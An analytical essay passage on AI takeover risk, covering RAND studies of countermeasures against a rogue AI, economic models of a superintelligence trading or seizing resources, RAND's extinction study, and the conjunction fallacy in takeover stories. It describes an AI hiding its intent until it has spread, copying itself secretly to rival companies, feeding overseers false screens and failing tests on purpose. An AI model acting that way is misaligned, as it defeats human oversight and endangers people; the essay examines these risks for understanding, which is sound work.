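A hostile AI is easiest to stop while it runs only on its developer's computers, where a few employees could shut it down. They would need a reason to do so, though. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that researchers might see some internal signs that a model was thinking about deception, but that these probably wouldn't convince anyone if the model had never behaved badly. An AI that waited to act could therefore avoid early detection.

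Once an AI has copied itself elsewhere, people could cut the power to the data centres it uses, or destroy them. This could work while the AI needs only a few large sites, because a data centre that draws as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. This approach stops working when there are copies in many countries, some of which might refuse to help or might have nuclear weapons. A government might also hesitate if the same computers ran its hospitals and electricity grid.

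Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined three last resorts that the United States could try alone and at short notice if an AI had already spread around the world (*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, 2025).

The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. A metal-clad building without windows would reduce the field inside tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse would probably damage the power grid more reliably, which people also need. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

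Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but also less effective. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the central directory of internet names have their headquarters in the United States, so the American government might be able to switch the directory off. After about a day, most people could no longer look up a website by its name. But a capable AI could use numerical addresses, which don't depend on the directory. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling over a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Even complete success would only confine the AI, and people would then have to hunt down its copies without the internet.

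Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs that would either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or delete it. He considers these speculative, and they could themselves get out of control. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so it is far more important to prevent that spread. He did not analyse more local measures, so his finding applies only to the last stage, when the AI has already spread.

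People would also have to agree on what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that if it was an AI, an effective response might be nearly impossible, because the agents had already spread so far. The designers had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise is weak evidence that it would occur, though it is better evidence that governments could lose valuable time working out whom to fight.

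Suppose they do find the AI's factories and bomb them. If the survivors can go on copying themselves, destroying a fraction *f* of the industry sets it back by

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f*))

Destroying 90 per cent of an industry sets it back 3.3 doublings. Recovering takes more than three years if the industry doubles every year, but only 53 days if it doubles every 16 days. Bombing is therefore much more useful early, when industry is growing slowly and is concentrated in fewer places. It would also do more damage than the formula implies if it hit something the rest of the industry couldn't replace, such as the only plant that made chips.

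Nuclear threats could also work only for a limited time. While an AI depends on power stations and factories that people run, a government could threaten to destroy them. But people depend on them too, so the AI might reasonably doubt that the government would do it. Once the AI's industry stood in deserts or underground and needed no human help, the threat would be easier for people to carry out but would deter the AI less.

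Preparation could keep some of these options open for longer. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to invest in resilience so that it can survive the arrival of advanced AI, whoever develops it first. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* notes that strong defences would also stop a dictator or company from using an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Better defences would make an attack harder, but it is much less clear whether they could stop an attacker far more capable than the engineers who built them.

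### Other AI systems as a check

The most promising defenders against a superintelligence are other superintelligences. LeCun argues that AI advances gradually and in many places at once, which implies that a hostile system would have rivals of similar ability. Karnofsky thinks that AI systems at different companies might find it hard to coordinate a takeover, and that several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and fight rogue ones. He says that the side of good has usually won when it had 90 per cent of the resources.

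Defenders with nine times the industry of a hostile AI might not keep their lead. Suppose the AI reinvests everything and doubles its industry every year, while the defenders consume half of their output and double every 20 months, as in Binder's example. The AI gains 0.4 of a doubling a year on the defenders and needs to gain 3.2 to draw level, which would take about eight years. If the AI doubled every 16 days and the ratio between the two growth rates stayed the same, it would take about four months. The defenders could consume less during a war, as countries usually do, and they would presumably use their advantage to attack before it disappeared. But they might lose it if they hesitate or don't know that a war has begun.

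The count also includes only AIs that are on humanity's side. Companies train their models in similar ways, so a flaw that makes one model turn against people could be present in the rest. Karnofsky accepts that if nearly all the AIs were trying to take over, humans would be in great trouble even if every AI wanted something different. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* doubts that a conflict between good and bad AIs would be "just a numbers game", partly because the good ones would have to keep creating more powerful successors, any of which might go wrong.

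A balance of power among hostile AIs might prevent any one of them from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, yet still leave people with no say in what happened. Britain and France spent much of the eighteenth century preventing each other from dominating North America. This gave several native peoples room to bargain for a time, but they didn't regain the continent. Rival AIs would be a real check on a takeover if people controlled most of them and could tell which ones they controlled.

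### Whether a superintelligence would trade instead

Economists have a more optimistic reason to doubt that an AI and humanity would fight, which they call comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the abler party can spend its time where its advantage is greatest and buy the rest. An AI that could both design spacecraft and mine zinc might prefer to design spacecraft and leave the mining to people.

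In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026, first posted in 2025) asks whether self-interest alone could restrain an AI that doesn't care about human welfare. In his example, the AI wants zinc that people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. He first assumes that people can punish theft, then removes their advantages one at a time.

If people lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it, they will punish it, and the AI will trade to avoid the punishment. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals of equal strength, people can flee to a rival, taking some of their productive capacity with them. The AI then does better by "skimming", which means stealing a little and leaving people enough that staying is worthwhile.

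If people have nowhere to go, a patient AI still has a reason not to take everything, because people who expect to lose all their zinc will stop producing it. Let *S* be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, *s* the smaller amount it gets in each later period, and *T* what it gets in every period by taxing people instead. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values the next period compared with this one. It chooses taxation if

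δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40. The condition becomes δ × 90 ≥ 60, so the AI taxes people if it values the next period at least two-thirds as much as the present one. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can be backed up and might last indefinitely.

His last case is an AI with only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on and offering to make more if the AI pays in advance. The AI may agree, because it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet.

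Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose credible punishments, they can't leave, and the AI is myopic, meaning it cares little about the future. He warns that some proposals to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals could therefore backfire.

The argument holds if people keep producing things the AI can't get more easily without them. Thompson assumes this by making *s* smaller than *T*. But an AI with capable robots could seize the mines and run them itself. If that gave it 120 in each later period, the left side of the condition would be negative and the right side would still be 60, so no amount of patience would make it choose taxation. A more patient AI would then have more reason to seize the mines, because it would value the robots' extra output more.

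Thompson argues that, because of comparative advantage, the AI would do better to leave simple work to people. This overlooks the resources needed to keep them alive. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. In a sunny place, Binder's solar film would generate about 80 kilowatts from that area, around 800 times the power a human body runs on. A person's work would have to be worth more to the AI than anything its machines could do with that electricity. Binder mentions the horses that worked in fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth their feed, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960.

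Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal and that people might pay it to limit the damage it caused, such as pollution. But an AI with no use for human labour could still want land, metal and sunlight, and people would have to offer it something it couldn't take.

His argument is therefore much stronger before an AI becomes self-sufficient than after. The assumption that the AI will be patient is also less safe in that earlier period than it looks, because developers replace their models every few months, and an AI that expects to be shut down soon has a short future whatever its goals are.

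Even where Thompson is right, in most of its cases the model gives reasons to expect that people would survive under an AI's rule, not that they would stay in charge. He accepts that his reasoning covers enslavement, in which the AI would give its human workers food, education and medical care only as far as this increased their output. People who must pay whatever tax an AI sets, and cannot escape or resist, have also lost control of their future.

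### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study Vermeer led with an engineer and a mathematician. He describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

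The team examined three ways an AI might cause human extinction. They thought that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, who might rebuild the population.

The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The main obstacle to extinction would be isolated communities, which an AI would have to reach in some other way.

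The third route was climate change. The team thought people could survive ordinary warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to produce and release that much without anybody stopping it.

Vermeer writes that causing extinction would be "immensely challenging" but that the idea isn't absurd. According to the team, an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without people. He thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally.

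The study is useful because it tests popular assumptions about weapons, and its finding about nuclear war is evidence against the idea that launching the missiles would be enough to cause extinction. It is much less useful as an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do, because the team examined only three known threats. Vermeer also writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of the three he studied, but an AI could cause extinction without intending to, for instance by covering farmland with solar panels.

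The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such risks, argues that RAND's team used the wrong test. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with the survivors. The percentage is misleading, because the German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb other cities. But the general point is right, and it removes much of the comfort that readers might take from RAND's numbers. A reader replied that RAND had chosen to study extinction and wasn't offering reassurance about anything else, which is also fair.

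Disempowerment is better supported as a danger than extinction. Of the four things on RAND's list, it requires only control of physical systems and the ability to persuade people and hide what is going on. The AI could keep relying on human workers and would not need to find every isolated community. Extinction requires disempowerment or something close to it, and then either a deliberate effort to kill the survivors or an industry that takes what they need to live. If the AI wants to outlast them, it must also become self-sufficient first. Someone could therefore accept all of RAND's findings about bombs, germs and gases, still think it likely that a superintelligence would overpower humanity, and be unsure only about what it would do with the survivors.

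## Why a single vivid example fails to convince

Like RAND's researchers, most doubters want a specific account of how AI could kill everyone. In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), the software engineer Jeff Kaufman wrote that people he talked to wanted an example, but he had never seen one he could believe. He listed five from people who take the danger seriously. In one, an AI converts everything it can reach into computers for calculating the digits of pi. In another, a drug prevents cancer by poisoning everyone who took it. In the longest, by the blogger Tim Urban, a handwriting machine called Turry is connected to the internet for an hour, and a month later people all over the world fall down choking. Kaufman complained that such stories invite replies like "but why wouldn't you just ...", and that critics who notice these gaps are much less willing to engage.

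Most of his examples also illustrate why an AI might do harm, when what's needed here is how it could. Urban skips the month in which a handwriting program finds a way to kill people on every farm on Earth, and the conditional claim depends entirely on what happens in that month.

More people made the request in 2023, after ChatGPT became popular. Michael Shermer, the editor of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote that he had read the "AI doomsayer" literature and saw no pathway from AI to extinction. Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023) that the story from a GPT-5 training run to the sudden death of his children had "a few too many gaps". He could imagine ways to fill them, but he could equally imagine a story in which GPT-5 saved the world, and he didn't see why the first was so much more likely. In *LLMs are not going to destroy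 the human race* (2023), the economics writer Noah Smith listed six ways in which humanity could die fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and extermination by robots, and argued that a language model had "no plausible mechanism" for bringing about any of them.

It is fair to ask for an example of how a superintelligence could overpower humanity. Kaufman points out that examples are very easy to give for other threats to human survival, and someone who can't describe any way for a disaster to happen may not have thought it through. But if the person answering refuses, on the grounds that nobody can foresee the plans of a much cleverer mind, they seem to be asking for faith. If they give an example, the listener looks for a fault in it, finds one, and concludes that the claim is wrong.

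Listeners often respond to an example by pointing out a precaution that nobody has taken yet. If they hear that an AI might order dangerous DNA by mail, they say the companies should check their orders. This is a sensible suggestion, but it won't stop the AI until somebody carries it out, and it may not stop a different plan.

### The example in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky gave the best-known example in June 2022, in the second of the 43 points of *AGI Ruin*. His general claim is that a powerful enough mind with even a modest connection to the outside world would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming capabilities that did not depend on human infrastructure. He illustrates this with nanotechnology. An AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades somebody to mix the results in a beaker. The mixture forms a crude factory, which builds better machines.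 These include "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

Yudkowsky called this his "lower-bound model". He meant it as an example of a plan that would be enough to win, not as a prediction of what would happen. If the beaker plan would work, a superintelligence could do at least that well, and people would have no reason to hope that it would choose a worse plan.

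Many readers nevertheless treated the story as the argument. In another post from March 2023, Aaronson described the "Orthodox AI doom scenario" as one in which an AI releases self-replicating nanobots "that turn us all to goo". According to titotal, the philosopher Émile Torres cited the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss the risk from AI, and called it "patently ridiculous". titotal could find no scientific paper that used the phrase, and traced it to a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. A reader who searched for the phrase would therefore find almost nothing except Yudkowsky and people quoting him, and might well conclude that he had made up the science.

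titotal's own essay then met a similar misreading. A commenter complained that it barely engaged with the case for AI risk, and titotal had to reply that it was never meant as a debunking of that case, only as an investigation of one proposed weapon.

Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the confusion, because he wrote that the lower bounds on nanotechnology were "sufficient to carry the point", so his argument did rely on them. A lower-bound argument persuades only people who accept the lower bound. If the example fails, the general claim could still be true, but the example no longer supports it. The best example is therefore a means of winning that almost nobody disputes, and Yudkowsky chose one whose feasibility experts have disputed for decades. He could reply that he was writing for people who already knew the basics, and he did tell everyone else to find a different introduction. But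 the passage reached a much wider audience. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a broader complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He says that some of the least sensible voices in the public debate of 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable.

### Why people misjudge detailed stories

Every story in which an AI builds nanomachines and then overpowers humanity is also a story in which an AI overpowers humanity. The detailed version can't be more probable than the general one, because it is one of the cases that the general one covers. In symbols, for any two events A and B,

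P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people easily break this rule, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and said that as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 per cent chose the second.

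The two psychologists suspected that some students had read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", so they tried other wordings, people and subjects.

| Participants | Task | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| 142 undergraduates | Choose the more probable statement about Linda | 85% |
| 75 undergraduates | The same statements, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the first | 57% |
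| 60 undergraduates | Choose which statement about Linda to bet on, for $10 | 56% |
| 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | Rate both statements about Linda | 36% |
| 103 physicians | Rank a patient's possible symptoms, alone and in pairs | 91% on average |
| 93 members of the public | Rank ways a Wimbledon final might go for Björn Borg | 72% |

The ambiguous wording probably explains some of the errors about Linda, but it can't explain the physicians' answers. Of the 62 asked, 60 said that when an answer listed only one symptom, they had not assumed the patient had no others. People do much better when they count cases in a group instead of judging a probability, so they can follow the rule if something helps them picture it.

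Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people answer by resemblance. Feminism fits Linda, so adding it to "bank teller" makes the description sound more like her. In a separate group, most students ranked Linda as most like a feminist, less like a feminist bank teller and least like a bank teller. Other students' rankings of probability were almost the same. A detail therefore makes a story more or less believable depending on how well it fits.

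This may explain why the same nanotechnology story grips some people and puts others off, although the experiments had nothing to do with AI. For a reader who already fears a superintelligence, tiny machines fill a gap in the story by giving it a weapon, but they fit so badly with the idea of AI as a chatbot that a reader who thinks of it that way finds the whole argument silly. Both readers are reacting to how well the parts of the story fit together, which is not a good guide to whether a superintelligence could win by some means.

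Yudkowsky knew about this problem long before he wrote *AGI Ruin*. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he warned that extra details can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable, and asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. In *Burdensome Details*, he responded to an imaginary forecast about China by asking "how do you know it will be China?" One could ask the same question about the beaker in *AGI Ruin*.

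But detail can also inform people. *Conjunction Fallacy* discusses an experiment in which one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group gave higher estimates for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. Taken together, the answers are inconsistent, but the second group may simply have learned of a cause that hadn't occurred to the first. A sceptic who can't think of any way for software to hurt people can learn from an example in the same way. A sensible sceptic would then raise their estimate of the general claim a little, and keep it above their estimate of the story.

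People also tend to judge a whole class by the members that come to mind most easily. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. They asked other people about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, which include all the "ing" words and more, and the median was 4.7. Ways for an AI to take power are similarly hard to think of, while killer nanobots are easy to remember. A listener who has dismissed the nanobots may therefore think there are almost no other ways.

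### One route and many

Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, and each is 90 per cent likely to succeed if the ones before it did. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

Now suppose there are five separate routes to a takeover, each with only a 10 per cent chance of working. If they are independent, so that the failure of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that at least one works is

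1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

A story that depends on ten steps will probably not come true, even if each step looks safe to assume. Five independent routes that each have a 10 per cent chance of success give a 41 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If the routes all succeed or fail together, that chance is only 10 per cent.

Real routes are likely to fall in between, because they share some requirements. Suppose that all five need the AI to keep running somewhere its developers can't reach, that this is 20 per cent likely, and that each route then works half the time. Each still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is

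0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 19 per cent

Adding more routes of this kind could never raise the total above 20 per cent, the chance of the requirement they share.

Sceptics can misuse the first calculation by cutting a story into ever smaller steps. Twenty steps that are each 90 per cent likely to work give the whole story only a 12 per cent chance, and almost any successful project in history would look hopeless if someone divided it finely enough. The usual mistake is to estimate each step as if the others hadn't happened. A system that has already done nine difficult things is probably capable enough to do the tenth. Sceptics also tend to leave out backups, which an opponent that can plan will look for. If every step in the ten-step story had an independent backup that was also 90 per cent likely to work, each step would succeed 99 per cent of the time, and the chance of the whole story would rise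 from 35 per cent to 90.

People who fear a takeover can misuse the second calculation just as easily. If fifty independent routes each have a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent, and fifty routes are easy to list. But a virus, a swarm of drones and hacked missiles all require the AI to escape control, avoid detection and get hold of equipment, so their chances of success are not independent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the steps that nearly every route requires, and describing another weapon does little to settle it.

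A list of routes can also be too short. Three years after rejecting all six routes on his list, Smith wrote in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026) that he had wrongly assumed language models could only talk to people, overlooking that computer code is also a language. He now saw a seventh way civilisation could end. AI might come to write the software for nearly all farm machinery, and people might starve if that software stopped working. He didn't think this was the most pressing danger, but his original conclusion had depended on his list being complete.

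### How much a failed example should matter

Readers of titotal's essay argued about what people should conclude when an example fails. One reader imagined a passenger, Alice, who says her ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, Alice says the ship will still sink, because it will hit a sandbar. She could be right, but that reader thought people should trust her prediction somewhat less, especially if she had repeated the boiler claim many times.

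Another reader objected that the real theory was sabotage, and that exploding boilers were only an example of how a saboteur might sink a ship, not the reason to expect it to sink. Somebody then replaced the saboteur with MacGyver, the television hero who can improvise his way out of anything, and said that learning the boilers were safe would not measurably change the odds. The reply was that if people chose the ten clearest ways for MacGyver to sink the ship and all ten proved impossible, they should be less confident that he could sink it, so ruling out even one should lower their confidence at least slightly.

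How much a failed example should lower the estimate depends on how likely that example had seemed. With five independent routes at 10 per cent each, ruling one out lowers the chance that at least one works from 41 per cent to 34. If the failed route had instead seemed 50 per cent likely, the chance would fall from 67 per cent to 34. So if nanotechnology proves impossible, people who had relied heavily on it should change their minds a lot, while people who regarded it as one possibility among many should change theirs only a little. A failed example is also some evidence about the judgement of whoever chose it, and so about the other routes that person recommends.

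After Smith changed his mind, the same dispute arose again. His greatest fear in 2026 was that a terrorist would use AI to design many deadly viruses and have automated laboratories make them. The biologist Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on computers, replied that deadlier viruses generally spread less easily, and that nobody has done the basic science needed to overcome this. Belshaw quotes Wilke with approval in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* and calls Smith's fear a form of magical thinking.

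Wilke's objection is a good reason to worry less about that scenario. It does not apply to farm machinery, or to an AI that takes control without killing anyone. The scenario was also a poor example of the claim that a superintelligence could overpower humanity, because it involves a human who wants to kill everyone, rather than an AI that does.

### The charge that nothing could refute the claim

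A sceptic may accept all these calculations and still feel cheated. Whenever they refute one example, they hear another, and when the examples run out they hear that a superintelligence would think of something nobody else has. Refuting examples can never defeat this argument. An inventor of perpetual motion machines could argue the same way, admitting that his first ten designs had failed but insisting that some design must work. Newport makes a related complaint about the idea that AI will improve itself without human help, calling it a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without engaging with the technical details.

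Part of the difficulty is that no number of failed routes to takeover can prove that every route would fail, although a single working one would prove that takeover is possible. Years of good behaviour would also prove little if Karnofsky is right that a hostile AI would do best to avoid suspicion. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can't learn from a failure that kills them all, which would mean that nobody could survive the only conclusive test.

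This is a serious objection, and repeating that the machine would be very clever doesn't answer it. Anyone who claims that "some route will exist" needs evidence that applies to routes in general. Physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the fault in its design, because conservation of energy rules out all such machines. Nobody has found a comparable law that would stop every attempt by a machine to take power from people, but that only leaves the question open.

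Computer security shows that we can test a prediction that someone will succeed even if we don't know how. Engineers don't call a network safe just because they have fixed the two holes they know about. Many companies hire outsiders to try to break in, without knowing what method the outsiders will use. A company can still predict that they will find some way in, and it would have good reason to doubt that prediction if one skilled team after another failed.

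Sceptics can protect their view from evidence too. Someone who dismisses every incident as just a chatbot, just a test or just bad engineering may never accept one as evidence. Aaronson avoided this by writing that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough to make him support a slowdown. Smith also set a good example by publishing a list of his mistakes.

### What would count against it

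A result counts against a claim if it is less likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that a superintelligence could win, which is odds of 4 to 1. They then see a result that they would expect 20 per cent of the time if they were right and 80 per cent of the time if they were wrong. Their new odds should be

4 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 1

or 50 per cent. If they would expect the result equally often either way, it should not affect their confidence at all. People on both sides would argue more usefully if they wrote down such numbers before a test.

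Several kinds of result would lower a reasonable person's confidence:

- Developers could let successive models try to escape from carefully built confinement, with human experts helping them. If much more capable models escaped no more often than weaker ones, a requirement shared by many routes would look harder to meet. The break-ins of 2026 point the other way, though in several cases people had left a connection open or removed safeguards.
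- AI systems could go on getting better at mathematics and programming but stop getting better at running businesses, directing laboratories and repairing machines. That would suggest that something other than thinking limits what they can do in the world. The improvement in Anthropic's shop with newer models is slight evidence against this.
- In realistic exercises, defenders with weaker AI but more people, money and computers could keep beating attackers with stronger AI, even as the gap between the AIs widened.
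- A detailed map of the supply chain for chips and electricity, of the kind that Cotra wants, could reveal many essential jobs that robots fail to learn even with good training. This would count mainly against a takeover that continued without people.

None of these tests would involve a superintelligence, and a model that understood what a test was for might fail on purpose. Advocates could therefore answer any reassuring result by saying that the system was too weak or was hiding its ability, and sometimes they would be right. But if systems improved year after year, the results stayed reassuring and the advocates never lowered their estimates, sceptics could fairly say that no evidence would change the advocates' minds.

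## Ways to explain the size of the threat

Writers who don't want to rely on a single story have tried analogies, deliberately weakened opponents, sets of scenarios and engineering calculations. These methods answer different doubts. A chess analogy may satisfy someone who asks why nobody can name the AI's plan, but it won't explain where the AI would get its electricity.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

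In his review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler uses chess to explain the book's distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls". A beginner who plays the former world champion Magnus Carlsen can make the easy call that they will almost certainly lose. Predicting how they will lose is a hard call, because a beginner who could predict all of Carlsen's moves could also play them, and would be as good as he is. Similarly, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

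Chess ratings put numbers on this. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, and a draw counts as half a win,

weaker player's expected score per game = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

titotal, the physicist who investigated Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria", used such ratings in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* to estimate a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Carlsen. Carlsen had a rating of 2853 and the program Stockfish 14 one of about 3549, so he could expect about 1.8 points from 100 games against it. Neither calculation involves a single move.

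But ratings summarise thousands of past games, and there is no record of past conflicts between people and superintelligences. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas humanity would start with nearly all the resources. In the discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a strong amateur reported beating Stockfish 16 at the first attempt when the program started without a rook. The same player lost badly to LeelaQueenOdds, a program built to play without its queen. Extra pieces can therefore make up for less skill, but how many are needed depends on how well the stronger player exploits human mistakes.

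A real conflict also allows moves that chess doesn't. People could switch off the computers before the AI had spread, and the AI could bribe some people to help it. Luck matters more too, as it does in poker, where a beginner sometimes beats a professional over an evening. The chess analogy explains well why nobody can list the AI's moves in advance. It is much weaker evidence about who would win, because it holds only if skill at thinking matters as much in a real conflict as it does in chess.

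### Looking forward from the past

Another method is to ask the listener to imagine how the present would have looked to people long ago. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, starts with hunter-gatherers of 15,000 years ago, who couldn't have pictured cities of millions or people flying through the air. *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses 1925, when most people had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator. Anyone who went back to explain social media to them would first have to change their whole picture of the world.

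The comparison is more useful when it is about weapons. A general in 1850 who knew about rifles, steamships and the telegraph could have guessed that ships would get faster and guns would reach further, but not that there would be nuclear bombs, because nobody discovered radioactivity until 1896. A European general in the year 1000 would have had trouble imagining even a musket, since gunpowder had not yet reached Europe. Either general could have written a sensible list of ways to lose a war that left out the later weapons that would matter most.

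This method has three weaknesses. People remember the advances that earlier generations failed to foresee but forget the ones that were predicted and never came, such as the atomic cars and Moon cities of the 1950s. Physicists also know far more about how ordinary matter behaves than they did in 1850, so a superintelligence would be more likely to make better use of known energy sources than to find a new one. The changes since 1850 took 175 years and the work of billions of people, so they show how much technology can change but not how quickly.

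Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* puts humanity in the AI's position to convey its speed. Slow, rather dim beings run humanity's universe as a simulation and make the stars flicker to send humanity pictures, one every ten years. Humanity, which in the story has an average IQ of 140, works out much of the physics of the outside world from the first few pictures. It studies the beings' psychology, persuades them to give it internet access and gets one of them to mix some vials that produce nanomachines. All this takes half a billion years for humanity and three days for the beings.

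The story works well on readers who think a program in a box would be helpless, because they imagine being in the box themselves and start thinking of things to try. But the speed difference is extreme, with humanity thinking about 60 billion times faster than its jailers. At 10,000 times, the illustrative speed that Yudkowsky and Soares use elsewhere, humanity would have 82 years instead of half a billion. That is still an enormous advantage, but a reader could more easily imagine the jailers winning. The ending also relies on the same mail-order nanotechnology as *AGI Ruin*, so a reader who rejects the nanotechnology can reject the story.

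Yudkowsky's moral was that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI gives this as the prime example of people overstating what intelligence alone can achieve. Over a one-metre fall, relativity's corrections to Newton's laws are around one part in 10¹⁶, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider the theory, not that it could confirm it, but readers can easily miss the difference. Someone telling this story to a sceptic should probably leave out the apple example.

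### Arguing from a weaker opponent

A lower-bound argument tries to show that an AI weaker than a superintelligence would already win. Karnofsky's estimate of how many human-level copies could run at once is an example. If a superintelligence can do everything the weaker AI can, then in the same circumstances

P(superintelligence wins) ≥ P(weaker AI wins)

A listener who gives the weaker AI a 30 per cent chance should therefore give a superintelligence at least 30 per cent. If they give the weaker AI no chance, the comparison doesn't help them estimate the superintelligence's chance.

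*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 post written partly in reply to Aaronson, Shermer and Smith, applies the method to weapons. The AI in its scenario is far more intelligent than people, but it gets only straightforward improvements on existing drones, computer viruses, germs and robots. An AI adviser at one company secretly installs copies of itself at the company's rivals, then persuades one of the companies to let it build useful drones and robots. Within a few years the rival powers all rely on such machines, and the economy no longer needs people. Human experts see false information on their screens, as Iranian technicians did when Stuxnet was destroying their centrifuges. According to the post, automating the economy would be harder than killing people afterwards.

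This scenario is a good reply to anyone who thinks the threat depends on exotic inventions, because its weapons are ordinary. But taking over the AI systems of every leading company and keeping the takeover secret for years would be an extraordinary achievement. A commenter on the post objects that the AI would never reach the final step if people kept control of the drones, robots and virus laboratories, or if other AIs could stop it.

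An explainer can also assume that the AI cannot improve itself or discover any new science. It then has to follow a plan that anybody can understand: earn money, hire people, gain influence, stop rival AIs from appearing, take control and automate industry. Sceptics can say which step they think would fail, which is more useful than calling the whole idea absurd. Stopping rivals is the step that deserves the most doubt, because an AI that failed at it would face opponents as capable as itself.

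The restrictions can also mislead people. A listener who hears about a limited AI may picture a clever criminal gang and wonder how a hero would defeat it. The explainer then has to point out that a real superintelligence wouldn't have those restrictions. The inequality is also easy to misuse, because it compares two AIs in the same circumstances. A weaker AI might beat an unprepared world, but a superintelligence might arrive in a world where people already had many capable AIs working for them.

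### Stories offered as illustrations

The second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a long story about an AI called Sable. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn't a prediction". They accept that each added detail makes that exact sequence of events less likely, but argue that many different sequences lead to the same end.

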